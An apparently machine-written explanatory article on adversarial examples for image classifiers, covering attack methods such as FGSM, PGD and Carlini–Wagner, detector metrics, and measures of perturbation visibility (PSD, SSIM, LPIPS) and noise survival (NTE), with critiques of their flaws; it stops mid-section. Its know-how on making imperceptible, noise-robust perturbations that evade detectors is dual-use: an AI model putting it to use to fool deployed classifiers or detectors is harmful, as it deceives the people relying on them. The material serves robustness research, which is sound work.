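# Detectability of adversarial examples and their tolerance of random noise: the measures and their limits

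## What is an adversarial example, and how does it differ from random noise?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a trained classifier give a wrong answer. A photograph of a panda still looks like a panda after the change, but the classifier names some other animal. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding such inputs for every image-recognition network they tried. Most of the evidence still comes from images.

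Researchers often measure how visible these alterations are to people and how much random disturbance they survive. Attackers care about both because a person may look at the image, and a camera, a compressor or a noisy channel may degrade it before it reaches the classifier. It is less clear whether these measures also predict that someone will catch the alteration, partly because "robust" and "detectable" each have more than one meaning in this literature.

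### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of a cat in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, is 32 pixels on each side. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, scaled from 0 to 1, so the image is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a class. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Suppose a toy network with three classes gives the photograph logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. This gives 86.7% for cat, 11.7% for dog and 1.6% for ship, and the network returns the class with the highest figure. Researchers treat these figures as probabilities and call the highest one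 the classifier's confidence, though the softmax does not guarantee that answers given with 87% confidence are right 87% of the time.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) defines the decision boundary between two classes, such as cat and dog, as the set of images whose logits for the two classes are equal. To change the classifier's label from cat to dog, an alteration has to move the image across this boundary.

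### The size of a perturbation

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three usual measures of its size, all of them Lp norms. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

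The three norms can rank the same perturbations very differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of the cat photograph by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an L0 of 1,024 pixels, an L-infinity of 0.031 and an L2 of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white instead gives an L0 of 1, an L-infinity of 1 and an L2 of 1.73. The L2 values are almost equal, although a faint shift over the whole picture and a white dot should look different. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms perfectly measures what people see, and later measures such as the perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) weight each change by the texture around it.

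### Aimed and unaimed changes

Definitions of "adversarial example" vary. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses the term broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an ordinary input. Much of the literature, including *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), uses it more narrowly, for a small perturbation of an input that the classifier handles correctly. Questions about the visibility of a change make sense only under the narrow definition, because they require an original to compare with.

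Random noise is also a perturbation, but it comes from a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian (bell curve), that doesn't depend on the classifier. To see why this matters, suppose that near the cat photograph, the toy network's cat logit minus its dog logit behaves like a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.025. This gap starts at 2. An attacker who knows the weights shifts each value by 8/255, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the gap by less than a thousandth, but together they lower it by 2.4. The dog logit now leads by 0.4, say 3.2 to 2.8, and the network returns "dog" with 58.4% confidence.

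If a coin toss decides which way each value shifts, the perturbation has the same L0, L2 and L-infinity size as the attacker's. But roughly half the shifts raise the gap and half lower it, so they almost cancel. The gap typically changes by about 0.04, and the classifier still labels the image a cat.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the difference essentially by treating the model's score as a weighted sum of its inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs. Noise with zero mean has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction. The argument applies to real networks as long as they behave roughly like a weighted sum close to a given image.

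Szegedy and colleagues had already compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained three small networks, each of which misread about 2% of unaltered test digits. Perturbations computed for a given network raised its error rate to 100%, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 left the error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable to people, left 51% of them correctly classified. The perturbations were also much less effective on other networks. Those computed for one network produced an error rate of 26.2% on a differently built network trained on the same digits, and 5.9% on one trained on a separate set.

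Training a network on random noise does little to protect it against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with a random shift of plus or minus ε at each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

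### How attackers find the perturbation

An attack is an algorithm that computes the perturbation. Untargeted attacks accept any wrong class, while targeted ones aim at a class that the attacker picks. A handful of attacks recur throughout the literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, works out for each input value which direction increases the classifier's loss (its training measure of error), and moves all values one step of size ε that way, which makes ε the L-infinity limit.
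- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and keeps the total change within ε.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure, usually with a random starting point inside the limit, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 perturbation: it treats the decision boundary as flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats from there until the label changes.
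- The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty that vanishes only when the target class wins, and its confidence setting κ (kappa) makes the algorithm press on until the target's logit leads all others by κ.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is sparse, meaning that it changes few pixels, picking at each step those that do most to raise the target class.

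FGSM, BIM and PGD keep the perturbation within a fixed size limit, whereas DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The size of that smallest perturbation is the adversarial distance. For the toy network, it can be calculated exactly with the formula that *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives for linear classifiers, which divides the gap between the logits by the length of the weight vector. The result is 2 divided by 1.39, or 1.44.

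No such formula exists for a real network, and a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the length of the shortest perturbation, since a better attack might find a shorter one. This bound can differ several-fold between attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's length with DeepFool and 12% with FGSM. They ran FGSM at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images.

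### Two things called robustness

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines two robustness properties of a classifier. Corruption robustness is the probability that the classifier answers correctly on an ordinary input after a random corruption such as Gaussian noise. Adversarial robustness is the probability that the classifier makes no errors within a distance ε of an ordinary input.

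Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, call an adversarial example itself robust if it keeps the attacker's chosen label after compression, resizing, noise or some other transformation. The direct way to measure this is a survival rate. If 70 of 100 successful adversarial examples still fool the classifier after noise is added, the rate is 70%. Noise tolerance estimation (NTE) is a shortcut that uses the gap between class probabilities and adds no noise.

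The amount of noise a classifier withstands on ordinary photographs, which matters to a defender, does not determine how much an adversarial example withstands, which matters to an attacker. In the toy network, the original photograph lies 1.44 from the boundary. The altered one was moved 1.74 toward the boundary, so it lies 0.30 beyond it. The same random noise is therefore much more likely to push the altered image back among the cats than to push the original out. An attacker can raise κ to place the altered image farther beyond the boundary, but this requires a larger perturbation.

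Recent evidence is consistent with this, though it concerns occlusion, not noise. In *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slid a small mask across CIFAR-10 images, measured how evenly the classifier spread its probability among the classes at each position, and averaged the results. The average was significantly higher for adversarial examples from nine attacks than for the original images. The two groups overlap, however, so a detector the researchers built on this measure was more than 62% accurate in most cases and 96.5% accurate at best.

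### Three things called detectable

Luo and colleagues use "detection" to mean detection by human eyes, so evidence that a perturbation escapes detection must come from human viewers or from a measure checked against them.

In other work, the detector is a program that flags an input as adversarial or accepts it, and it is judged by its record on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary inputs. Such a program may detect a change that no person could notice. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) added random noise to each input and measured how the logits shifted. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported catching 99% of adversarial examples from a PGD attack that changed no pixel value by more than 2/255, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary images.

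"Detecting" can also refer to finding the weakness before any attack has taken place. An engineer may test a classifier to learn whether small perturbations could fool it, and the test is judged by whether it finds the errors that an attack shows to exist. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that an attack could fool a standard ImageNet network on 94.2% of the photographs they tested. Random perturbations up to ten times as long as the adversarial one produced an error on only 2.5% of those vulnerable photographs.

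Success in one of these senses does not imply success in the others. Carlini and Wagner could make an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change people cannot see. Their result does not show whether a detector would flag the images or whether a routine test would have revealed the classifier's weakness.

### Detection rates and AUC

Most detectors score each input and flag those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags.

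A detector's true positive rate means little without its false positive rate, because both depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector gives four adversarial images scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five ordinary images scores of 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. If it flags every image that scores above 5, it catches three of the four adversarial images and wrongly flags one of the five ordinary ones, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches all four adversarial images but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 7.5 eliminates the false positives but lowers the true positive rate to 50%.

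The AUC (the area under the curve that plots the share of adversarial inputs flagged against the share of ordinary inputs flagged) summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the adversarial image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 85%. A score unrelated to whether an input is adversarial would give 50%.

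An AUC below 50% means that the score tends to rate ordinary images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. If the two groups in the example swapped scores, the AUC would be 15%. Reversing the score would restore the 85%, but the designer has to know in advance to reverse it. If one attack requires the reversal and another doesn't, no single choice works for both.

A detector with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the threshold where it is used. Suppose a system receives a million ordinary images and 100 adversarial ones a day. At a false positive rate of 1%, it raises 10,000 false alarms a day, so even with a 99% detection rate, only about one in a hundred flagged images is adversarial. For such a system, the detection rate at a very low false positive rate matters more than the average over all thresholds.

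All these figures depend on which images are in the two groups. If every ordinary image is clean, a score that reacts to any disturbance of the pixels will look like a good detector of attacks. Researchers can check for this with a noise-matched control, an ordinary image plus random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation. The figures also depend on whether the adversarial examples come from an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or from an informed attacker, who knows how it works and builds the perturbation to get past it.

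## How is the visibility of a perturbation measured?

An Lp norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, so a perturbation has the same norm on a clear sky as on a bed of gravel, even though people see it more easily on the sky. Vision researchers use the term contrast masking for this effect, in which the variation already present in part of an image hides further variation added there. Luo and colleagues illustrate it by changing ten pixels in a photograph by the same amount, once on a cluttered desk and once on a plain black bag. The changes are easy to notice on the bag but hard to find on the desk.

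*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives a similar comparison. A perturbation of at most 4/255 was visible in flat regions such as sea and sky. A method that favoured textured areas produced perturbations that were very hard to notice, although their largest change averaged 14.5/255. Both comparisons rest on the researchers' own impressions of sample images, but their results agree.

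### The perturbation sensitivity distance

Luo and colleagues turned contrast masking into a distance, which later work calls the perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD). The calculation starts with the local standard deviation around each pixel xᵢ of the original image. Take the square of n by n pixels centred on xᵢ, and let μ be their average value. Then

SD(xᵢ) = √( Σ (xₖ − μ)² / n² ),

where the sum runs over all n² pixels in the square. With n = 3, the square holds the pixel and its eight neighbours. The sensitivity of a pixel is the inverse of this deviation, Sen(xᵢ) = 1/SD(xᵢ), so it is high where the image is smooth. The distance multiplies the change δᵢ at each pixel by that pixel's sensitivity and adds up the results:

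PSD = Σ δᵢ · Sen(xᵢ) = Σ δᵢ / SD(xᵢ).

If the local deviation is 0.02 in the sky and 0.2 in the gravel, changing one pixel by 0.03 adds 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 to the PSD in the sky and 0.03/0.2 = 0.15 in the gravel. An attacker who has to stay under a fixed PSD can therefore change ten times as many pixels by this amount in the gravel as in the sky.

Luo and colleagues based an attack on this measure. In each round, it ranks the pixels by how much a change would help the attacker's target class, divided by the pixel's sensitivity, and alters the top 20 by 0.01. To test visibility, they ran the attack on the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with randomly assigned target classes, and stopped as soon as the classifier gave the target class. The average PSD was 44.78 on MNIST and 51.98 on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.34 and 92.25 for JSMA, which pushes a few pixels to their maximum value regardless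 of where they lie.

An attack that picks pixels for their low sensitivity should score well on a sum of sensitivities, so these numbers don't show that PSD tracks what people see. The independent evidence is a figure showing eight images before and after alteration, in which the researchers judged their own attack the least visible and JSMA the most. They did not test any other viewers. They also looked at images to choose a PSD of 70 as the level below which a perturbation "would not raise much human attention".

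Their discussion of the results describes the distances as larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and attributes this to the uniform background of the digits, but the reported distances are smaller on MNIST for both attacks.

### Problems with the definition

The sensitivity is undefined where all the pixels in a square have the same value, because the local deviation there is zero. This happens across much of every MNIST image, where the background is uniform. A small constant can replace the zero, but the constant then determines the result. A change of 0.03 on a black background counts as 3 if the constant is 0.01, and as 30 if it is 0.001.

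The formula also uses signed changes, so increases and decreases can cancel. If one sky pixel rises by 0.03 and its neighbour falls by 0.03, the two contributions are 1.5 and −1.5, and the PSD is zero. The formula has to use the magnitudes of the changes to avoid this.

When PSD is computed from the magnitudes of the changes, it is a weighted sum that grows with the number of pixels. Pixel values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so every weight is at least 2. If an attack shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the PSD is at least 193, whatever the image shows. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, a shift of just 1/255 in every value gives a PSD of at least 1,180. A PSD limit of 70 set for one image size therefore can't be applied to another.

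Because PSD adds up magnitudes, it also tends to give a few large changes a lower score than many small ones. If the local deviation is 0.2 everywhere, shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 gives a PSD of 482, while turning a single black pixel white gives a PSD of 15, even though the two perturbations have almost equal L2 length. Viewers probably would not find the white pixel thirty times harder to see.

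Contrast masking does not specify the size of the square. Luo and colleagues give 3 by 3 as their example, while *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (2024) computes local deviations over 9 by 9 blocks to decide where to hide changes in artworks. The choice matters most near edges. For example, a black pixel might lie in a black area, with a white area beginning three columns to its right. The 3 by 3 square is entirely black, so the sensitivity is undefined. In the 9 by 9 square, two of the nine columns are white, so the deviation is 0.42 and a change of 0.03 counts as only 0.07.

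Later versions fix some of these problems. *IAP* (2025), an attack that hides a perturbation inside a small patch of the image, penalises visible changes with a sensitivity-weighted distance that uses absolute values and divides by the patch's area. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) adapts the idea to tables of numbers, which have no neighbouring pixels, by dividing each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation across the dataset.

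Other versions introduce new errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses PSD as one measure of imperceptibility and explains it as Luo and colleagues do. But the framework's published code (Zhao, 2019) multiplies each change by the local deviation instead of dividing by it. The change of 0.03 then counts as 0.0006 in the sky and 0.006 in the gravel. This reverses the measure, so attackers score better by altering smooth regions. Anyone comparing PSD values from different papers has to check which calculation produced them.

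### PSD beside distortion and structural similarity

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) made the largest early set of PSD measurements with *DEEPSEC*, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. They ran 16 attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and recorded three kinds of visibility measure for the adversarial examples that succeeded. Carlini (2019) objected in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that faulty implementations had distorted the results.

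Normalised Lp distortion, which was measured alongside PSD, is the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the original image. For example, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74 on an image with an L2 norm of 30 is a distortion of 5.8%. Normalising makes images of different brightness and size easier to compare, but it doesn't account for where in the image the changes fall.

The other measure was structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images and falls as they diverge. appliedAI, a German AI institute, gives the formula for two image regions x and y:

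SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)).

Here μ is a region's average value, σ is its standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two regions. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. In practice, researchers compute SSIM in many small windows and average the results.

SSIM has contrast masking built in as well, although the formula hides it. Suppose y is x plus zero-mean noise with standard deviation s that is unrelated to x. The averages are then equal, the covariance is σₓ², and the formula reduces to

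SSIM = (2σₓ² + C₂) / (2σₓ² + s² + C₂).

With s = 0.03 and C₂ at its usual value of 0.0009, the similarity is 0.65 in the sky, where σₓ is 0.02, and 0.99 in the gravel, where σₓ is 0.2. In a perfectly flat region, where PSD is undefined, SSIM still gives a similarity of 0.5.

When an attack changes every value by the same amount, its average PSD on a fixed set of images gives almost no information about visibility beyond the size of that change. FGSM moves every value by ε, except those that reach black or white before moving that far, so the PSD of an image is roughly ε times the sum of its sensitivities. Doubling ε therefore roughly doubles the PSD. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves the full distance, the PSD is at least 614 at an ε of 0.1 and at least 1,229 at 0.2.

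SSIM falls as the L-infinity limit rises, but it also varies between images at the same limit. The adversarial images in *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, have an average SSIM of 0.85 at a limit of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. At 16/255, the standard deviation across images is 0.12. *RAID* does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible, because a low measured distortion does not show that people would miss the change.

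Reporting several measures together may add less than it seems to. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares L2 length, SSIM and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) on adversarial medical images, across 1,260 attack configurations against one family of networks. The rank correlation between PSNR and L2 was −1.0, because PSNR is a decreasing function of the squared L2 length when images have the same size. The rank correlation between SSIM and PSNR was 0.97, so SSIM put the configurations in nearly the same order as PSNR, which does not account for texture. None of the three measures was appreciably related to how often the attacks succeeded.

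### What people see

Since 2025, several groups have asked people to look for the perturbations. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 participants 50 images each, made up of ten bird photographs in their original form and with perturbations at L-infinity limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Participants did poorly at the low limits and almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They identified most of the perturbed images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

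Participants missed perturbations whose PSD could be far above 70, even though the conditions favoured detection: they had seen examples of perturbed images beforehand, and four out of five pictures were perturbed. The pictures were 224 pixels on each side, so a full shift of 1/255 has a PSD of at least 1,180. Luo and colleagues' limit is therefore not a threshold of visibility for perturbations spread over a whole image.

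The L-infinity limit isn't a measure of visibility either. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that answer questions about images, includes two small human studies. In one, participants labelled 25 perturbed and 25 unmodified images. They identified 42% of the perturbed images at a limit of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants identified more than 80% at 8/255. The studies used different attacks, images and instructions, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

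The second study compared four attacks directly, all at 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of two versions of M-Attack. Attacks with the same limit can therefore differ greatly in visibility. The percentages are not detection rates, because all 40 images were perturbed and the average had to be 50%.

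To capture such differences, researchers often use learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal activations layer by layer. Its designers fitted the weights of this comparison to human judgements about which of two distorted images is closer to an original. A lower LPIPS means the images are more alike. In *VeilLens* (2026), a study of visual privacy, two attacks with the same limit of 8/255 differed by a factor of 7.7 in LPIPS. The researchers attribute this difference to one attack changing 99.3% of pixels and the other 61.3%.

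LPIPS has its own weakness, because it is computed with a neural network and adversarial perturbations affect neural networks. appliedAI tested this by comparing two groups of altered photographs. The first contained adversarial examples made with PGD against the network VGG-16. For the second, the researchers added the same perturbations to other photographs, where they looked similar. The classifier's error rate was 99% on the first group but only 7.2% on the second.

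When LPIPS used VGG-16 as its network, it tended to give the adversarial group higher distances, although there was little visible difference to justify them. With AlexNet, the gap nearly vanished for PGD but returned for another kind of attack, which limits how far pixel brightness moves across the image. appliedAI concluded that comparing attacks still requires human surveys. PSD and SSIM avoid this particular problem because neither uses a network.

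*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of measures with human judgements. It covers six unrestricted attacks, which recolour or partly redraw an image instead of keeping its pixel changes within an Lp limit. Each of 346 participants rated 50 original and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of the original and altered images differed by no more than 0.2. The difference was much larger than that for all six attacks.

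They then computed 15 measures that compare an altered image with its original, including SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, and correlated each measure with the altered images' average ratings. The table gives the best measure for each attack. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the number of participants and the number of images they rated.

| Attack | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, originals | Best measure | Rank correlation with ratings | Ratings per altered image |
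|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | TOPIQ | 0.46 | 8.8 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | PieAPP | 0.17 | 3.4 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | PSNR | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | TOPIQ | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | TOPIQ | 0.10 | 10.4 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | TOPIQ | 0.14 | 2.3 |

TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, did best overall, but its correlation with the ratings exceeded 0.3 for only one attack. Noise in the ratings may be part of the problem, because an average of two people's opinions is unreliable and no measure could predict it well. But noise doesn't explain the result for AdvPP, which had the most ratings per image and the weakest correlation.

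Measures that compare whole collections of images did worse. A score combining them with TOPIQ ranked NCF first, although participants found its strong recolouring the easiest to recognise. Fazlija and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rate the images on the same scale. Its ratings were closer to the participants' for most attacks, but it gave AdvPP's images an average of 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while participants gave them −0.52.

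PSD was not among the 15 measures, and neither of the other two human studies reports it. Of the 15, SSIM most resembles PSD. Its correlation with the ratings for SemAdv was only 0.07, the lowest of all the measures, even though most of them did best on that attack. This is weak evidence against PSD, because SemAdv shifts the colours of an entire image, while contrast masking concerns small changes hidden in texture. A fair test would place perturbations of equal size in smooth and textured regions and check whether PSD predicts which ones viewers find.

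## How is the noise tolerance of an adversarial example measured?

Noise tolerance estimation (NTE) adds no noise to the image, whereas the survival rate is measured by disturbing it. The two measures can give almost completely different results for how well an adversarial example withstands noise or compression.

### The gap between probabilities

NTE comes from Luo and colleagues, who argued that high confidence in the wrong class does not by itself make an adversarial example robust. Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image gives "ship" a probability of 0.6. If one other class has the remaining 0.4, ship leads by only 0.2, but if the other nine classes share it equally, ship leads by 0.56. The researchers illustrate this with two adversarial versions of one photograph, both classified as a ship with a probability of 0.6. After JPEG compression, the version with the larger lead was still classified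 as a ship, with a probability of 0.5. The other was classified as a dog, with 0.52 for dog and 0.36 for ship.

They therefore designed their attack to maximise the gap between the target class t and its closest rival:

Gap(x*) = P_t − max P_i, for i ≠ t.

The maximum of the probabilities P_i is awkward for an attack that follows gradients, so the attack uses log(Σ e^(kP_i))/k instead, which approaches the maximum as k grows. For probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, it gives 0.84 when k is 1 and 0.2000005 when k is 100.

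In *DEEPSEC*, Ling and colleagues averaged the same gap over all the successful adversarial examples from an attack and reported the result as NTE. The gap runs from 0, where the wrong class only just wins, to 1, where it has all the probability. The toy network gives the attacked cat photograph a probability of 58.4% for dog and 39.2% for cat, so the gap is 0.19.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the formula and describes it as measuring how much noise an example can tolerate before its wrong label changes. But the formula gives the difference between two probabilities from a single pass of the image through the classifier, not an amount of noise. Only experiments can show whether a larger difference goes with more tolerance.

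*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* uses NTE to judge the classifier instead of the attack, and treats a high value as a sign of vulnerability. This can rank classifiers wrongly because NTE leaves out failed attacks. If an attack fools one classifier on only two images in a thousand, but with high confidence, and fools another on every image by a narrow margin, the first classifier has the higher NTE.

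### Counting survivors

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defined a forerunner of the survival rate, the "destruction rate", for any transformation of an image. Among images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, the destruction rate is the share that the transformation returns to the correct class. The survival rate of an untargeted attack is 100% minus the destruction rate.

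Luo and colleagues count more strictly. Their attack is targeted, so an example survives only if it keeps the attacker's chosen class. Suppose an attack turns 100 cats into ships, and after noise the classifier labels 60 of them ships, 25 dogs and 15 cats. The survival rate is 60% by the targeted count and 85% by the untargeted one. Comparing a targeted attack with an untargeted one is therefore misleading unless both rates are based on the same count.

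The untargeted count can also include errors caused by the disturbance itself. Kurakin and colleagues printed images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. In one group of unattacked images, the classifier labelled all the original files correctly but only 81.8% of the photographs. An adversarial image that is misclassified because of the printing and photographing still counts as a survivor. Noise strong enough to make every image unrecognisable could give an untargeted attack a survival rate near 100%. Researchers can check for this by reporting the error rate on ordinary images after the same disturbance.

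The targeted count usually gives lower figures in recent work too. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that choose where to click on a screen. JPEG compression and blur both cut the success of its targeted attack to below 5% on the two models tested, a sharper fall than for the untargeted attack. The two attacks compute different perturbations, so the counting rule may not fully explain the difference.

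Some researchers define survival by confidence instead of by label. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested four attacks that use only a classifier's reported scores to make it label cats as dogs. They counted an example as surviving JPEG compression if its confidence fell by less than 0.05. Of the examples from their own attack, ECLIPSE, 18.67% survived, compared with 15.33% for the Square Attack, 2% for SimBA and 1.33% for SimBA-DCT. Confidence fell by less than 0.3 for 89.33% of the ECLIPSE examples and 26.67% of the Square Attack examples.

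Neither threshold gives the share of images that the classifier still labelled as dogs. An example whose dog score drops from 0.95 to 0.70 fails the strict test although the classifier still labels it a dog. One whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.26 passes the loose test although another class probably now scores higher.

### How many samples a survival rate needs

An adversarial image may fool a neural network under one draw of Gaussian noise but not the next. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, nobody can compute exactly how often a network will return each class under such noise. Researchers have to estimate this by adding many separate draws of noise to the image and counting the classes returned.

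If the true survival probability is p, an estimate from N independent draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a margin of error E requires

N = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / E².

| Margin of error | Draws needed if half survive | Draws needed if 90% survive |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 385 |
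| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many draws. The formula fails when every draw survives, because it then gives a margin of zero. In that case, a researcher can be 95% confident that the true probability is above roughly 1 − 3/N. It takes about 300 draws without a failure to establish a survival probability above 99%, and about 3,000 for 99.9%.

A thousand noise draws on a single image give a precise survival rate for that image but almost no information about the attack in general. To estimate the attack's average survival rate, it is better to draw once for each of a thousand images, which also averages over the differences between them. Blur and compression with fixed settings give the same result every time on a given image, so only testing more images improves the estimate.

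### Why NTE can mislead

A linear classifier with two classes is simple enough that the two measures can be compared exactly. Let m be the margin by which the wrong class's logit exceeds the right class's on an adversarial image. This margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Let w be the vector of weights and ‖w‖ its length.

Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every pixel value changes the margin by a weighted sum of Gaussian variables. That sum is also Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s‖w‖. The example survives unless the change wipes out the margin, so

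survival = Φ(m / (s‖w‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

The softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the right class the remainder. The difference between them is

NTE = (1 − e^(−m)) / (1 + e^(−m)) = tanh(m/2).

The length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, appears in the formula for survival but not in the one for NTE. If m is 2 and s is 0.1, NTE is 0.76 whatever the weights are. When ‖w‖ is 5, typical noise changes the margin by 0.5, and the wrong label survives more than 99.9% of draws. When ‖w‖ is 40, typical noise changes the margin by 4, and the wrong label survives only 69% of draws.

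The difference comes from how far each image lies past the decision boundary. This distance, m/‖w‖, is 0.4 for one image and 0.05 for the other, and survival depends only on its size relative to s.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant also changes NTE. Engineers sometimes do this to match a classifier's confidence to how often it is right. It changes the probabilities but not the label of any image, noisy or not. The constant multiplies both m and ‖w‖, so it cancels out of the survival formula.

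| Classifier | m | ‖w‖ | Distance past boundary | NTE | Survival at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow slope | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.76 | above 99.9% |
| Steep slope | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Shallow slope, logits divided by 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | above 99.9% |
| Steep slope, logits multiplied by 5 | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.9999 | 69% |

After rescaling, the example with an NTE of 0.10 withstands noise far better than the one with an NTE of 0.9999. The toy network's cat also tolerates noise well despite a low NTE of 0.19. The dog logit leads by 0.4 and ‖w‖ is 1.39, so if we ignore the ship class, 99.8% of draws at s = 0.1 leave the label at "dog".

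NTE does work for a single linear classifier at a fixed noise level, because both measures then rise with m and rank adversarial examples in the same order. A neural network behaves like a linear classifier only near a given image, and its slope can vary between images and between the examples produced by different attacks. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice.

### Survival under Gaussian noise

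In the most direct early test, Luo and colleagues compared their gap-maximising attack on CIFAR-10 with an iterative version of FGSM, JSMA, and L-BFGS, the attack from Szegedy and colleagues that searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. All four attacks had the same limit on visibility, a perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) of 70. Luo and colleagues then added Gaussian noise at five strengths and counted the examples that were still classified as the target class.

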